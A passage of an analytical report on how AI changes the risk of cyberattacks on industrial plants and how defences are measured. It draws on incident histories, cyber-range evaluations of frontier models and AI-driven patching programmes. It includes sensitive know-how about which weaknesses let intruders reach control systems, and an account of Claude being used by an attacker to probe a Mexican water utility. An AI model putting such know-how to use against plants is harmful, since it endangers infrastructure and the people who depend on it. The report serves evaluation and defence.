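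*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued instead that using machine learning to model an industrial process would reduce failed attacks by advanced groups but not help less sophisticated ones. That makes sense for a model trained on a plant's own data, which only a capable intruder could collect. A general-purpose model that explains refrigeration to anyone who asks should help novices more.

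Attackers who want to be sure of the result need similar equipment to rehearse on. They can buy many controllers second-hand, but a turbine or a chemical reactor is harder to get. AI could help them write a simulation instead, but it would be only as accurate as their information about the plant. A small error in it could mean that the real attack causes a routine shutdown rather than the intended explosion.

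Many dangerous processes also have an independent safety system, with its own sensors and controllers, that shuts them down when a reading goes too high. A model might find flaws in that system's software, but it could not override a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens under pressure regardless of computer commands.

The last difficulty is causing lasting damage. Engineers design plants to stop safely when something goes wrong, so an attacker who makes clumsy changes will often cause only a stoppage that staff can reverse in hours. Breaking a large machine usually requires keeping it in a harmful state long enough, while hiding this from the operators and preventing the safety system from shutting it down. AI could help plan the sequence and fake plausible readings, but even the machine's owner would find it hard to know how much stress a particular worn bearing will tolerate.

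### When isolation fails

The devices behind an air gap are often old and unpatched. Controllers can stay in service for decades, and owners who rely on the air gap see little reason to update them. Many controllers execute any command they receive, because their designers assumed that only trusted machines would share the network. A plant can therefore go from very hard to very easy to attack once somebody connects a modem.

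An invented example illustrates the size of the change. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of crossing a working air gap, a 20% chance of finding the right commands, a 50% chance of making the equipment obey them and a 10% chance of defeating the safety system. The attacker needs all four steps to cause damage but only the first three to cause a stoppage. Suppose also that AI raises the chance of finding the right commands to 60% and of making the equipment obey them to 90%, but doesn't help with the air gap or the safety system. If a forgotten modem bypasses the air gap, the chance of getting in rises from 2% to 80%.

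| Air gap | Attacker's goal | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Stop the plant | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Working | Damage the plant | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| Bypassed | Stop the plant | 8% | 43% |
| Bypassed | Damage the plant | 0.8% | 4.3% |

AI multiplies the attacker's chance of success by 5.4 in every row, which adds 35 percentage points to the chance of stopping the plant if its gap has failed, but less than one point if the gap works. The modem has a larger effect than AI, multiplying every chance by 40. An evaluator who labels this plant "isolated" based on an old network diagram could therefore be wrong about its hardness by a factor of 40.

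Such mistakes are probably common. *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) reports that the number of industrial devices reachable from the internet was still rising in October 2026, despite the year's hacking campaigns. In July, attackers locked water controllers that were exposed in this way. Barriers inside the plant network give a site a second chance to stop an intruder. According to the SANS Institute, an American security training organisation, intruders moved quickly from entry to impact where networks were flat and poorly segmented, while a sound layout made the same intrusions slower and easier to notice. A zone's separate IEC 62443 scores could show that a plant restricts data flow well but has weak login controls.

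### Stuxnet, Ukraine, Triton and Poland

Stuxnet is the best-known attack to have crossed an air gap and broken machinery. Researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had reached the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on removable drives or contractors' computers. It used four zero-days in Windows to spread, then changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. According to the control-system specialist Ralph Langner, an earlier version interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure.

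The security company Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers, and that they would have needed a copy of the plant's control equipment for testing. News reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially confirmed this. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of the total. Iran replaced them within months, so even a state operation that overcame every barrier only delayed the plant's work.

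The attackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in December 2015 had an easier way in, because the control systems allowed remote access without a second login factor. They sent malicious email attachments to three regional power companies, spent months in the office networks and stole passwords for the remote access. They then opened circuit breakers from the operators' screens, and about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The attackers also corrupted the software of devices that linked the control centres to the substations, so staff had to drive out and close breakers by hand. The companies worked without full remote control for months.

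A year later, attackers hit a single transmission substation near Kyiv with malware that could send commands to grid equipment automatically. Part of the city lost power for about an hour. In a 2019 analysis, the researcher Joe Slowik concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable the relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents, which could have caused physical damage when staff restored power. This attempt failed because of a programming mistake. The group had months of access and detailed knowledge of grid communications, but caused only a short outage.

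The Triton malware directly targeted a plant's safety system. According to Security Magazine's *MITRE Engenuity releases first ATT&CK evaluations for industrial control systems security tools*, a Russian state research institute developed it, and attackers used it in an operation that shut down a Saudi refinery. By the time investigators discovered it in 2017, the intruders had reached an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. Each controller had a physical key that could block changes to its program, but staff had left the keys in the position that allowed changes. The malware also used a previously unknown flaw in the controllers.

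The physical result was two emergency shutdowns, according to a US indictment unsealed in 2022. The safety controllers detected a fault and stopped the process, as designed. The attackers, backed by a specialised research institute, had overcome most of the barriers, but a mistake in the last stages exposed them. This part of the attack might have failed even without better software if someone had turned the keys after the previous maintenance job.

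The attacks on Poland on 29 December 2025 met much weaker barriers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes destructive attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Every farm had an internet-facing remote-access gateway that did not require a second login factor. Many of the controllers and other devices behind it still had their default passwords. The farms often had separate internal networks, but the attackers controlled the gateway between those networks.

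The attackers damaged the software of controllers at the farms' substations, apparently with some automation. The grid operator lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but they kept generating electricity. CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. Some simple barriers did work. Where staff had changed the password on an operator's computer, the attackers failed to guess it and the computer survived.

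The large heating plant was better defended. Intruders had been in its network on and off since the spring, stealing passwords and looking at industrial systems, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the spring and winter intruders were the same. When intruders tried to erase the plant's data in December, security software detected and blocked the attempt. The same software had detected a likely password theft months earlier, but that had not kept intruders out of the network.

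A loose air gap failed to protect a smaller heating plant that serves about 50,000 residents. The attackers came in over a private mobile network, which was separate from the public internet but let any device on it communicate with any other, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). *Hackers Cross From IT to OT Through a Private APN in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they had started at a wind farm's internet-facing gateway. CERT Polska found that many other Polish organisations used the same configuration, and believes this was the first real attack to use such a route.

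The attackers stopped a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. Staff began recovery at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruders were still in the network (The Hacker News, 2026), and customers lost neither heat nor power. CERT Polska attributes the campaign to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while The Hacker News reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it to a different group with moderate confidence. The cost of the operation is unknown, but much of what the attackers did at the farms required no secret knowledge, and someone with far fewer resources could have logged in with the same default passwords.

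Among public cases, only Stuxnet destroyed a large amount of a plant's main machinery. The other attacks mostly caused stoppages or damaged the control equipment, even after months of preparation. These cases are a biased sample, since owners may hide damage and attackers may hold back. They still support treating stoppage and lasting damage as separate goals with very different hardness.

### AI in industrial attacks in 2026

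In January 2026, an attacker broke into the office network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, using Claude for most of the technical work. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, says the attacker had shown no prior interest in industrial systems. While exploring the network, Claude found a server that linked the offices to the plant's systems, identified it and judged it an important target. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

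AI reduced the knowledge the attacker needed to recognise industrial equipment and see why it mattered, but a decent password was enough to stop the attack at the next barrier. The server was reachable from the office network, so the attack did not test a strict air gap. Dragos concluded that current models speed up known techniques but do not provide new industrial ones. That was a fair reading of an attack from early 2026, though models have improved a great deal since.

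In August, American agencies including the NSA and CISA warned that attackers were using AI against Siemens controllers (Kovacs, *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*, 2026). The attackers used AI to write scripts for getting into exposed controllers and for what they did afterwards (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, 2026). Because these controllers were exposed, they were no longer isolated when the attackers reached them.

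Laboratory tests suggest that newer models can do more than the Monterrey attacker managed. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that Claude could help develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use. In October, Booz Allen tested models on real equipment in a closed laboratory. According to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), the models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one scenario, they got from a compromised device at the network's edge to the industrial network in just over 16 minutes.

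That is strong evidence that unfamiliar industrial equipment no longer stops the best models once they can reach it. It is weaker evidence that they can damage the equipment, because making a machine move is much easier than breaking it.

The security company Frenos instead tested ten models on planning industrial attacks. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that three of them produced complete plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models did so in only 18–32% of attempts, and the best foreign model with freely available weights did so in 36%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check whether the gap reflects ability or something else, such as refusals.

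Frenos gave the models information about each target, so they did not have to find it themselves. A follow-up could repeat the test with only the information an outsider could find. If the 90% result fell to 20%, secret plant knowledge would still be a serious barrier, and protecting drawings and configuration files would help defenders a lot. If the result hardly changed, defenders could not rely on keeping plant details secret to stop an attack.

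### Cooling Tower

The Decoder reports that AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The attack passes through ordinary IT systems before it reaches the industrial ones. As in The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending. The range therefore doesn't test attacks on systems behind a strict air gap.

The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed to complete the range. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the IT sections. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also got stuck on the IT steps, and that no model had completed the range at that point. These failures are weak evidence that industrial systems were beyond AI, because the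 models had hardly been tested on them.

AISI reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%. But the result does show that the model could complete the industrial steps once it got past the IT ones.

If all seven steps were equally difficult, the model passed each one about 84% of the time (0.3^(1/7) ≈ 0.84), compared with 98.4% on The Last Ones. Steps in the two ranges clearly differ in difficulty, so the number of steps is a poor measure of hardness. The average also doesn't show where the difficulty lay, which, judging by the earlier failures, seems to have been in the IT section.

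AISI's newest results do not change this assessment. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy simulates an IT network, not a plant. Earlier models got stuck in the IT section of Cooling Tower, so the two Astra models that solved Zero Energy would probably do well there. It is unclear how they would perform against a plant defended as carefully as Zero Energy.

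### From a simulated plant to a real one

*ICSrange* (2019) uses virtual machines to imitate much of a plant, including an office network, a buffer zone, a supervisory network and controllers that run simulated water tanks. The paper demonstrates an attack that passes from the office network to the tanks. A range like this can test whether a model finds the route, recognises the controllers and sends commands they accept. Those results should carry over reasonably well to real sites, because real controllers receive the same kinds of message.

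Simulated physics carries over less well to real plants. A simulated tank fails only in the ways its builder programmed, so a model might "destroy" it with a change that a real tank would survive, or miss a weakness that the simulation leaves out. Real plants also have relief valves, undocumented repairs and staff who notice an odd noise. Mistakes have worse consequences for an attacker there, because unexpected traffic can disrupt sensitive equipment and alert the operators, whereas a model on a range can start another run.

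But a real site's network may be easier to get through than a simulated one. Many devices at the Polish farms had default passwords, which a test designer might have rejected as unrealistic. Success on Cooling Tower is therefore decent evidence that a model could reach and operate the controllers at a plant with poorly separated networks, but poor evidence that it could destroy the machines they control.

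Physical test sites can narrow the gap. For a NATO defence exercise, the SANS Institute built an environment with nearly 70 real industrial devices, including controllers and operators' screens. Adding an independent safety system and a small machine that could break would let testers see whether a model can damage equipment or only stop it. They would need to report how far each run got, because reaching the plant network, stopping a pump and ruining it are different results.

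Testing a strict air gap would require a different set-up. The model would write software using only the documents an attacker could plausibly obtain. Testers would carry the software into a copy of the plant and run it once, without sending the results back to the model. A model that succeeded would have replaced much of the engineering effort behind Stuxnet, but the attacker would still need someone to take the software inside.

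## Measuring how well real organisations are defended

A test on a cyber range shows what a model can do to one network. To estimate harm from that result, a developer also has to know how many real organisations have similar defences. A model that reliably beats unmonitored networks is a much bigger problem if most companies' networks are unmonitored than if only a few are.

Nobody publishes a count of organisations at each level of hardness. Surveys, certificates, scans, patching records, insurance claims and security tests all give partial evidence, and each leaves out particular kinds of organisation.

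### Surveys and certificates

The UK government surveys businesses about their defences every year. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the science and technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office, interviewers questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025.

| What businesses reported | All | Medium (50–249 staff) | Large (250 or more) |
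|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in five basic areas | 24% | 51% | 70% |
| A policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| A second login factor on the network or any application | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Security monitoring tools, or any monitoring of user activity | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| A formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| Action on all of the government's "10 Steps" | 3% | 13% | 30% |

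The five areas are firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and updates. A baseline-protected target must also have a second login factor, so at most 24% of businesses claim to have everything that label requires.

These answers are self-reported, and many respondents were not specialists. In businesses with fewer than ten staff, only 3% of respondents had an IT job. Across all businesses, 18% did not know whether their firm held any of the main security certificates, although the interviewers had asked for the person most responsible for cyber security. The questions are also easy to satisfy. A firm with a second factor on one application can answer yes, and a policy of patching within 14 days does not prove that anyone follows it.

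The survey leaves out sole traders and most public bodies. It also included only 155 large businesses, so the 70% figure has a margin of error of at least 7 percentage points either way. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) criticised the survey for not communicating this kind of uncertainty clearly enough.

The share of businesses that identified a breach or attack in the previous year is one of the survey's best-known results, but it is a poor guide to hardness. It was 69% for large businesses and 42% for the smallest. Large firms attract more attackers and are probably better at noticing them, so a high figure may partly reflect good defences.

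Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme covering the same five areas, provides a check on what firms say. Firms can get the standard certificate through a verified self-assessment, and the higher level, Plus, adds an independent technical audit. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), a security vendor's analysis of government data, counts 46,245 certificates issued in the year to June 2026, of which 15,185 went on to Plus. By employer size, the certificates issued are equivalent to 52% of large employers, 24% of medium ones, 7.4% of small ones (10–49 staff) and 1.4% of those with fewer than ten staff. CyberSmart's source data look sound, because the quarterly figures for the year to March 2025 add up to within two certificates of the 37,298 in the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*.

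The survey gives a lower figure than the certificate count for large businesses and a higher one for small businesses. In the survey, 35% of large businesses said they held the certificate, but the number issued to large organisations in 2025 equals 48% of the number of large employers. For small businesses, the survey figure is 12% and the count gives 6.7%. A large company can hold several certificates for different networks, which inflates the count. Some small firms may have reported a certificate that had expired. A single correction for self-reporting would therefore be wrong for at least one of these groups.

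A Cyber Essentials certificate has become a better marker of baseline protection since April 2026, when the scheme made a second login factor mandatory on all cloud services (Northants Chamber, *Important Cyber Essentials Updates from April 2026*). But existing accounts got a six-month grace period, and ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* includes a warning that many certified organisations still patch reactively or informally. Many firms also have the controls without seeking a certificate. Certificates therefore give a rough lower bound of about 3% for the share of UK employers with baseline protection, and the survey gives a rough upper bound of 24%.

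### Scans and patching records

Internet-wide scans don't rely on self-reports. Shadowserver's *Vulnerable Exchange Server Report* describes daily scans of every address in IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, for vulnerable Microsoft Exchange mail servers. The scans mostly identify vulnerable servers by the version number they display. Using counts of this kind, Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2025), warned in October 2025 that 92% of the roughly 33,000 Exchange servers it knew of in the country were running versions that Microsoft had just stopped supporting.

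A server's version number does not always show how well it is protected. CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily bulletin from Austria's national response team, lists security updates that Microsoft released in September 2026 for those same versions, for customers with extended support. A server that looks abandoned may therefore have current patches. BSI (2024) judged at least 37% of German Exchange servers to be at serious risk and 15% very likely safe from one critical flaw. It could not tell for the other 48%, because the owner might have turned on a protection that the version number doesn't reveal, so the share at serious risk could have been anywhere from 37% to 85%.

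Scans like these count servers, not organisations. A company whose email runs in Microsoft's cloud has no Exchange server to find, so the 92% describes only organisations that still run their own. CISA instead scans organisations that sign up for its service, and CISA (2025) covers 7,791 of them in critical infrastructure. Shares of organisations can be calculated from these scans, but those that sign up are probably more careful than those that don't. Like the scan of American water systems, neither kind of scan reveals much behind a login page.

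Patching records come from inside the network. Verizon found that the median time to fix an exploited flaw completely was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that the data covers more than 13,000 organisations, and that the median organisation had 16 such flaws to deal with, up from 11.

Qualys, a security company that contributed to Verizon's analysis, reports a much shorter median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Both figures could be right if Qualys counts each affected machine separately. For example, a company that patched 95 of its 100 machines in nine days and the last five in 43 would fit both. The longer time is more relevant to hardness, since an attacker may need only one unpatched machine. Even in Qualys's data,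 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before, and about 9% had no prospect of being closed soon.

These records probably make the average firm look better defended than it is, because they only include organisations that look for flaws. The dates can be unreliable too. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) studied 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found evidence of a patch for only 15.7% of them. In its first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates came from a data collector that had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. Comparing patching times with exploitation times therefore requires checking what each date means.

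### Insurance claims, tests and vendors' scores

Insurance claims show which organisations lost money, but they cover only those with insurance, which are not a random sample. DSIT and the Home Office found that 47% of businesses had some cyber insurance, usually as part of a wider policy. 8% of the smallest firms had a dedicated policy, compared with 32% of large ones. One charity told interviewers that insurance would be prohibitively expensive without Cyber Essentials, so insured organisations may have better defences than others.

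Most incidents are also too small to lead to a claim. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and even at the 95th percentile the cost was £4,000. A rise in claims, like the one Chubb reported among smaller firms, could come from weaker defences, more attacks or more policies. To tell these causes apart, an insurer would have to publish claims per policy alongside the controls each customer had.

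Penetration tests, in which an organisation pays experts to try to break in, come closest to measuring hardness as defined here, because they have an attacker, a goal and a deadline. But only 13% of UK businesses had one in the previous year. Those firms probably take security more seriously than most, and they rarely publish the results.

Audits are slightly more common, at 18% of businesses, but 28% of the audited firms used only their own staff. Many audits cover paperwork. The survey asked about three governance topics, and 77% of audited businesses said their audit checked whether a security strategy existed. Cyber Essentials Plus is more useful because an outsider tests the systems, but the published figures count only the firms that passed. The number that failed, and why, would be better evidence of how well ordinary firms' beliefs match their defences.

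Security vendors also publish maturity indexes, which give organisations a score or level. These deserve particular caution because the vendor decides which controls count and how much, often draws the sample from its own customers, and may sell the product that would improve the score. Even an unbiased score doesn't measure how likely a particular attacker is to succeed.

Abbasi concludes from the Qualys records that no extra spending on staff, tools or processes can close the patching gap, and that companies need the automated system Qualys recommends. Although the data are good, Qualys is a vendor with an incentive to promote its own remedy. The records show that the workload grew faster than companies could patch, but they include no comparison of companies that adopted the automated system with similar companies that hired more staff.

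### The security poverty line

Wendy Nather, a security specialist, coined the term "security poverty line" for the level of resources below which an organisation can't afford effective security. *The Security Poverty Line, and junk food* (2011), a post on Nather's blog, Idoneous Security, describes a rough survey of what $2,000 would buy. It would mostly buy firewalls, antivirus software and a scanner that would list problems the organisation couldn't afford to fix, and it wouldn't cover monitoring.

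Organisations below the line tend to stay there, because they run everything on old, tangled systems that cost too much to replace. They also depend heavily on outside suppliers. In a later talk summarised by Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, Nather added expertise and influence to the list of what these organisations lack. For example, a medium-sized British business told DSIT's interviewers that it had adopted a new customer database even after pointing out that the database didn't support a second login factor.

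Nather's prices are 15 years old, but the 2025 survey shows a similar pattern. Most businesses had malware protection (81%) and firewalls (74%), but only 32% had used security monitoring tools in the past year. Nather's account suggests that advice alone won't move many firms out of the weakly defended group. It also suggests that these firms' hardness is linked through shared suppliers, since 64% of small firms use an outside security provider.

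However, the line can move. The share of the smallest firms that require a second login factor rose from 35% to 43% in a year, so an estimate of how many organisations fall below the line should state the date it applies to.

### Estimating the share at each level

To combine the sources, an evaluator first has to choose markers for each label that somebody can check. The table gives one possible set.

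| Label | Markers | Best available source | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly defended | An exploited flaw left open, an exposed administration page, or important accounts without a second factor | Scans and audits | Weaknesses behind the login page |
| Baseline-protected | None of these, and updates installed within 14 days | Surveys and Cyber Essentials Plus | Policies that staff don't follow |
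| Actively defended | Internal barriers, and staff who find and remove a test intruder | Penetration tests | Firms that never commission one |
| Isolated | No outside connection, confirmed by inspection | Site visits | Connections added after the visit |

The next step is to correct for false answers. Suppose x is the true share of firms with baseline protection, t is the share of those firms that correctly claim it, and f is the share of all other firms that wrongly claim it. The share claiming protection is then tx + f(1 − x), so:

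x = (share claiming protection − f) / (t − f)

Auditors could estimate t and f by visiting a few hundred of the surveyed firms, chosen at random. If, for illustration, t is 90% and f is 15%, the survey's 24% becomes (0.24 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 12%. With the same t, the result is 17.5% if f is 10%, and under 6% if f is 20%. The result is very sensitive to f because most firms lack the protection, so even a small share of them wrongly claiming it adds a lot to the total.

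The same formula corrects for weaknesses that scans miss. If a scan finds serious weaknesses at 30% of organisations, and inspections show that it detects half of the weak organisations and raises no false alarms, then t is 0.5, f is zero and the true share of weak organisations is 60%.

Correcting each source separately is not enough, because their errors can be correlated. A firm that has forgotten an old server will answer the survey wrongly, and may also leave that server off the list it gives to a scanner. It would be better to survey, scan and audit the same random sample of firms. The same work is also needed outside the UK, since the FortiGate attacker alone reached devices in over 55 countries.

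### How the shares change the result

In the earlier S-shaped curve, AI help raised an attacker's chance of success by 0.10 against an easy target, 0.46 against a moderate one and 0.016 against a hard one. Suppose that 70% of organisations are weakly defended, 29% are in the middle and 1% are very hard to attack. If attackers try all of them equally often, the average rise is:

0.70 × 0.10 + 0.29 × 0.46 + 0.01 × 0.016 ≈ 0.20

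About two-thirds of this comes from the middle group, which contains fewer than a third of the organisations. The next table changes the shares by using the survey's 24% for all organisations above the weakly defended group, and keeps the guess of 1% for the very hard group.

| Weak / middle / very hard | From weak | From middle | From very hard | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 29% / 1% | 0.070 | 0.133 | 0.0002 | 0.20 |
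| 76% / 23% / 1% (survey as reported) | 0.076 | 0.106 | 0.0002 | 0.18 |
| 88% / 11% / 1% (survey corrected to 12%) | 0.088 | 0.051 | 0.0002 | 0.14 |
| 40% / 55% / 5% | 0.040 | 0.253 | 0.0008 | 0.29 |

The weakly defended group contributes most once it makes up more than about 81% of organisations, a threshold that lies between the survey's own figure and the higher, corrected one. With t at 90%, the corrected figure reaches 81% when about 9% of unprotected firms wrongly claim to be protected. An error rate that a telephone survey can't reveal could therefore change whether a developer decides to test a model mainly on weak networks or on moderately defended ones.

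The fourth row also shows that better defences can increase the average effect of AI. When firms move from the weak group to the middle one, attackers succeed less often without AI, but AI raises their success rate by more. Better defences still help, because the overall success rate with AI falls from 90% in the first row to 79% in the fourth.

Weighting by harm changes the answer again. The next table uses the same 70/29/1 split but multiplies each contribution by the harm from one successful attack, which is set to 1 for an ordinary weakly defended firm.

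| Harm per success (weak / middle / very hard) | From weak | From middle | From very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 3 / 300 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 1 / 3 / 3,000 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| As in the first row, but 1% of weak targets count as 500 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The very hard group matters most only if a success there does about 830 times as much harm as a success in the middle group. Few companies with good security are that important. In the last row, one in a hundred weakly defended organisations is something like a water utility or a hospital supplier, which is enough to make the weak group the largest source of added harm. A random sample of 2,000 firms would contain only about 14 such organisations, too few to measure their defences well, so evaluators would need to survey critical services separately.

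All these results also depend on the attacker's skill and choice of victims, so an evaluator would have to repeat the calculation for each kind of attacker and weight each group of organisations by the number of attempts it is likely to face.

### Detection and response

The boundary between baseline-protected and actively defended targets is the hardest to measure, because it depends on whether someone notices an intruder and acts in time. The UK survey's 48% for logging and monitoring includes any firm with a monitoring tool or any monitoring of user activity, even if nobody reads the results. Its 25% for incident response plans shows only how many firms have a written plan. Cyber Essentials does not test monitoring at all, and an external scan can't show whether a security team is watching for intruders.

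Records of real attacks give an incomplete picture of how well organisations are defended. Mandiant's median of 14 days before detection comes from intrusions serious enough for somebody to call in investigators. A company that expels an intruder within ten minutes may never report it, and a company that never notices an intruder can't report it. Insurers likewise see the attacks that caused losses but few that a security team stopped.

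Other parts of hardness are almost as poorly measured. The survey's closest measure of internal barriers is the share of businesses that said they had separate Wi-Fi networks for staff and visitors, which was 38%. It found that 88% had backups, but did not measure how many could restore their systems from them within a week.

Testing directly how quickly firms respond to a suspected attack would be fairly cheap. Testers could get permission from a firm's managers, without warning its technical staff, to set off a harmless but suspicious event on one computer at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. They would then record how long it took for someone to disconnect the computer. A random sample of 300 firms would be enough to estimate the share that responded within an hour to within about 6 percentage points. Many firms would refuse, and those that agreed would probably be better prepared than the rest, so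 the result would be an upper estimate.

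## How target hardness changes when defenders use AI

Even a perfect survey of defences would soon be out of date, because AI is changing how fast people find and fix flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated run in which the company's models confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on a large share of the world's servers. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. A fully patched server might have counted as hardened the day before OpenAI published this in November 2026. Each fix makes a server harder to attack once installed, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was, so servers without the fix become easier to attack.

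### From discovery to installation

A flaw in widely used software goes through six steps before an organisation is safe from it, and AI has sped up the early steps far more than the late ones.

| Step | What AI now does | What still waits on people |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searches large amounts of code for flaws | Little |
| Checking | Reproduces suspected flaws on test machines | Engineers weed out false alarms and judge severity |
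| Report | Drafts reports and helps find who owns the code | Maintainers have to read them |
| Patch | Writes and tests fixes | Maintainers review each change |
| Release | Little | Software makers test fixes and publish new versions |
| Installation | Little | IT staff test updates and schedule downtime, unless the software updates itself |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that serious flaws found by its model take two weeks to patch on average. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to completely fix an exploited flaw. Halving the time organisations take would save about three weeks, compared with one week from halving the time to produce a patch. The two-week average is probably too low, because it leaves out flaws that maintainers hadn't finished patching, which were the majority.

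Until a fix is released, defenders are racing anyone who might find the same flaw independently, and afterwards they are racing attackers who compare the old code with the new. That comparison can begin before the release. Techzine reports that Linux developers quietly fixed a flaw called Dirty Frag, an outsider identified it from the code change, and the flaw's original discoverer then had to publish in a hurry.

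The models that help defenders also help attackers. Anthropic tested two of its models on flaws that Mozilla had already patched in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Software could find and patch flaws without human help even before the current AI models. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American military's research agency, DARPA, competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. But the contest did not require overworked maintainers to accept the fixes for the planted flaws, or customers to install them.

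Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, had to deal with those people. It gave about 50 makers and operators of important software access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. After almost five months, Garrity (2026) counted the results again in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, using Anthropic's public ledger.

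The British trial was smaller. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search the government's published code. The table compares these programmes.

| Programme | Found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, planted flaws | 54 | Not applicable | 43 |
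| Glasswing, serious open-source flaws, May 2026 | 6,202 (the model's estimate) | 530 | 75 |
| Glasswing, all severities, after almost five months | 26,153 | About 2,500 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |
| UK government trial | 407 | Not applicable | All critical weaknesses; total not given |

None of these numbers measures how many systems have installed the fixes. Even the Glasswing fixes covered only 14% of the reported flaws in May and either 8% or 17% later, depending on which of Anthropic's two totals is right. Anthropic said in May that many reports were still within the 90 days it normally allows maintainers, that it was probably missing some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The 90-day explanation was weaker by the time of Garrity's count, because that period had ended for reports made before June.

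In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of how few flaws had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Garrity also questions the accuracy of the findings, because Anthropic has withdrawn more of them (245) than maintainers have fixed. That comparison is too harsh, because the withdrawn findings make up only 9% of the ledger. This fits Anthropic's claim that about 91% are real, unless many of the unresolved reports also turn out to be wrong.

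The severity ratings are less reliable. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A developer that counts serious flaws using its own model's ratings could report about 1.8 times as many as maintainers would.

Organisations can fix flaws faster in code they own because they don't have to persuade volunteers to accept the changes. Using Claude Security with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, companies patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

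OpenAI's equivalent, Codex Security, is part of Daybreak, its programme for helping defenders. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), Codex Security had scanned over 30,000 codebases by June. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. The larger figure warrants more caution because OpenAI gives no error rate for the automatic judgements.

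The British trial cost £13,000 in model use, or about £32 per finding, but this excludes the cost of the staff who checked the results. Staff time can matter a lot, as AISI found when it used several models to look for flaws in a copy of its own cloud platform. For under £150, one model found a serious flaw, a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Searching the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time, because experienced engineers had to separate real problems from deliberate design choices and flaws that other parts of the code already blocked.

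OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* reports that when the company searched its own systems for flaws, AI wrote all the patches, and only 0.53% of the fixes later had to be undone. But follow-up checks found that some patches engineers had accepted into the code were not running on the company's machines. An organisation can therefore count a flaw as fixed while attackers can still use it, even when it owns the code and writes its patches in minutes.

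### The growing pile of patches

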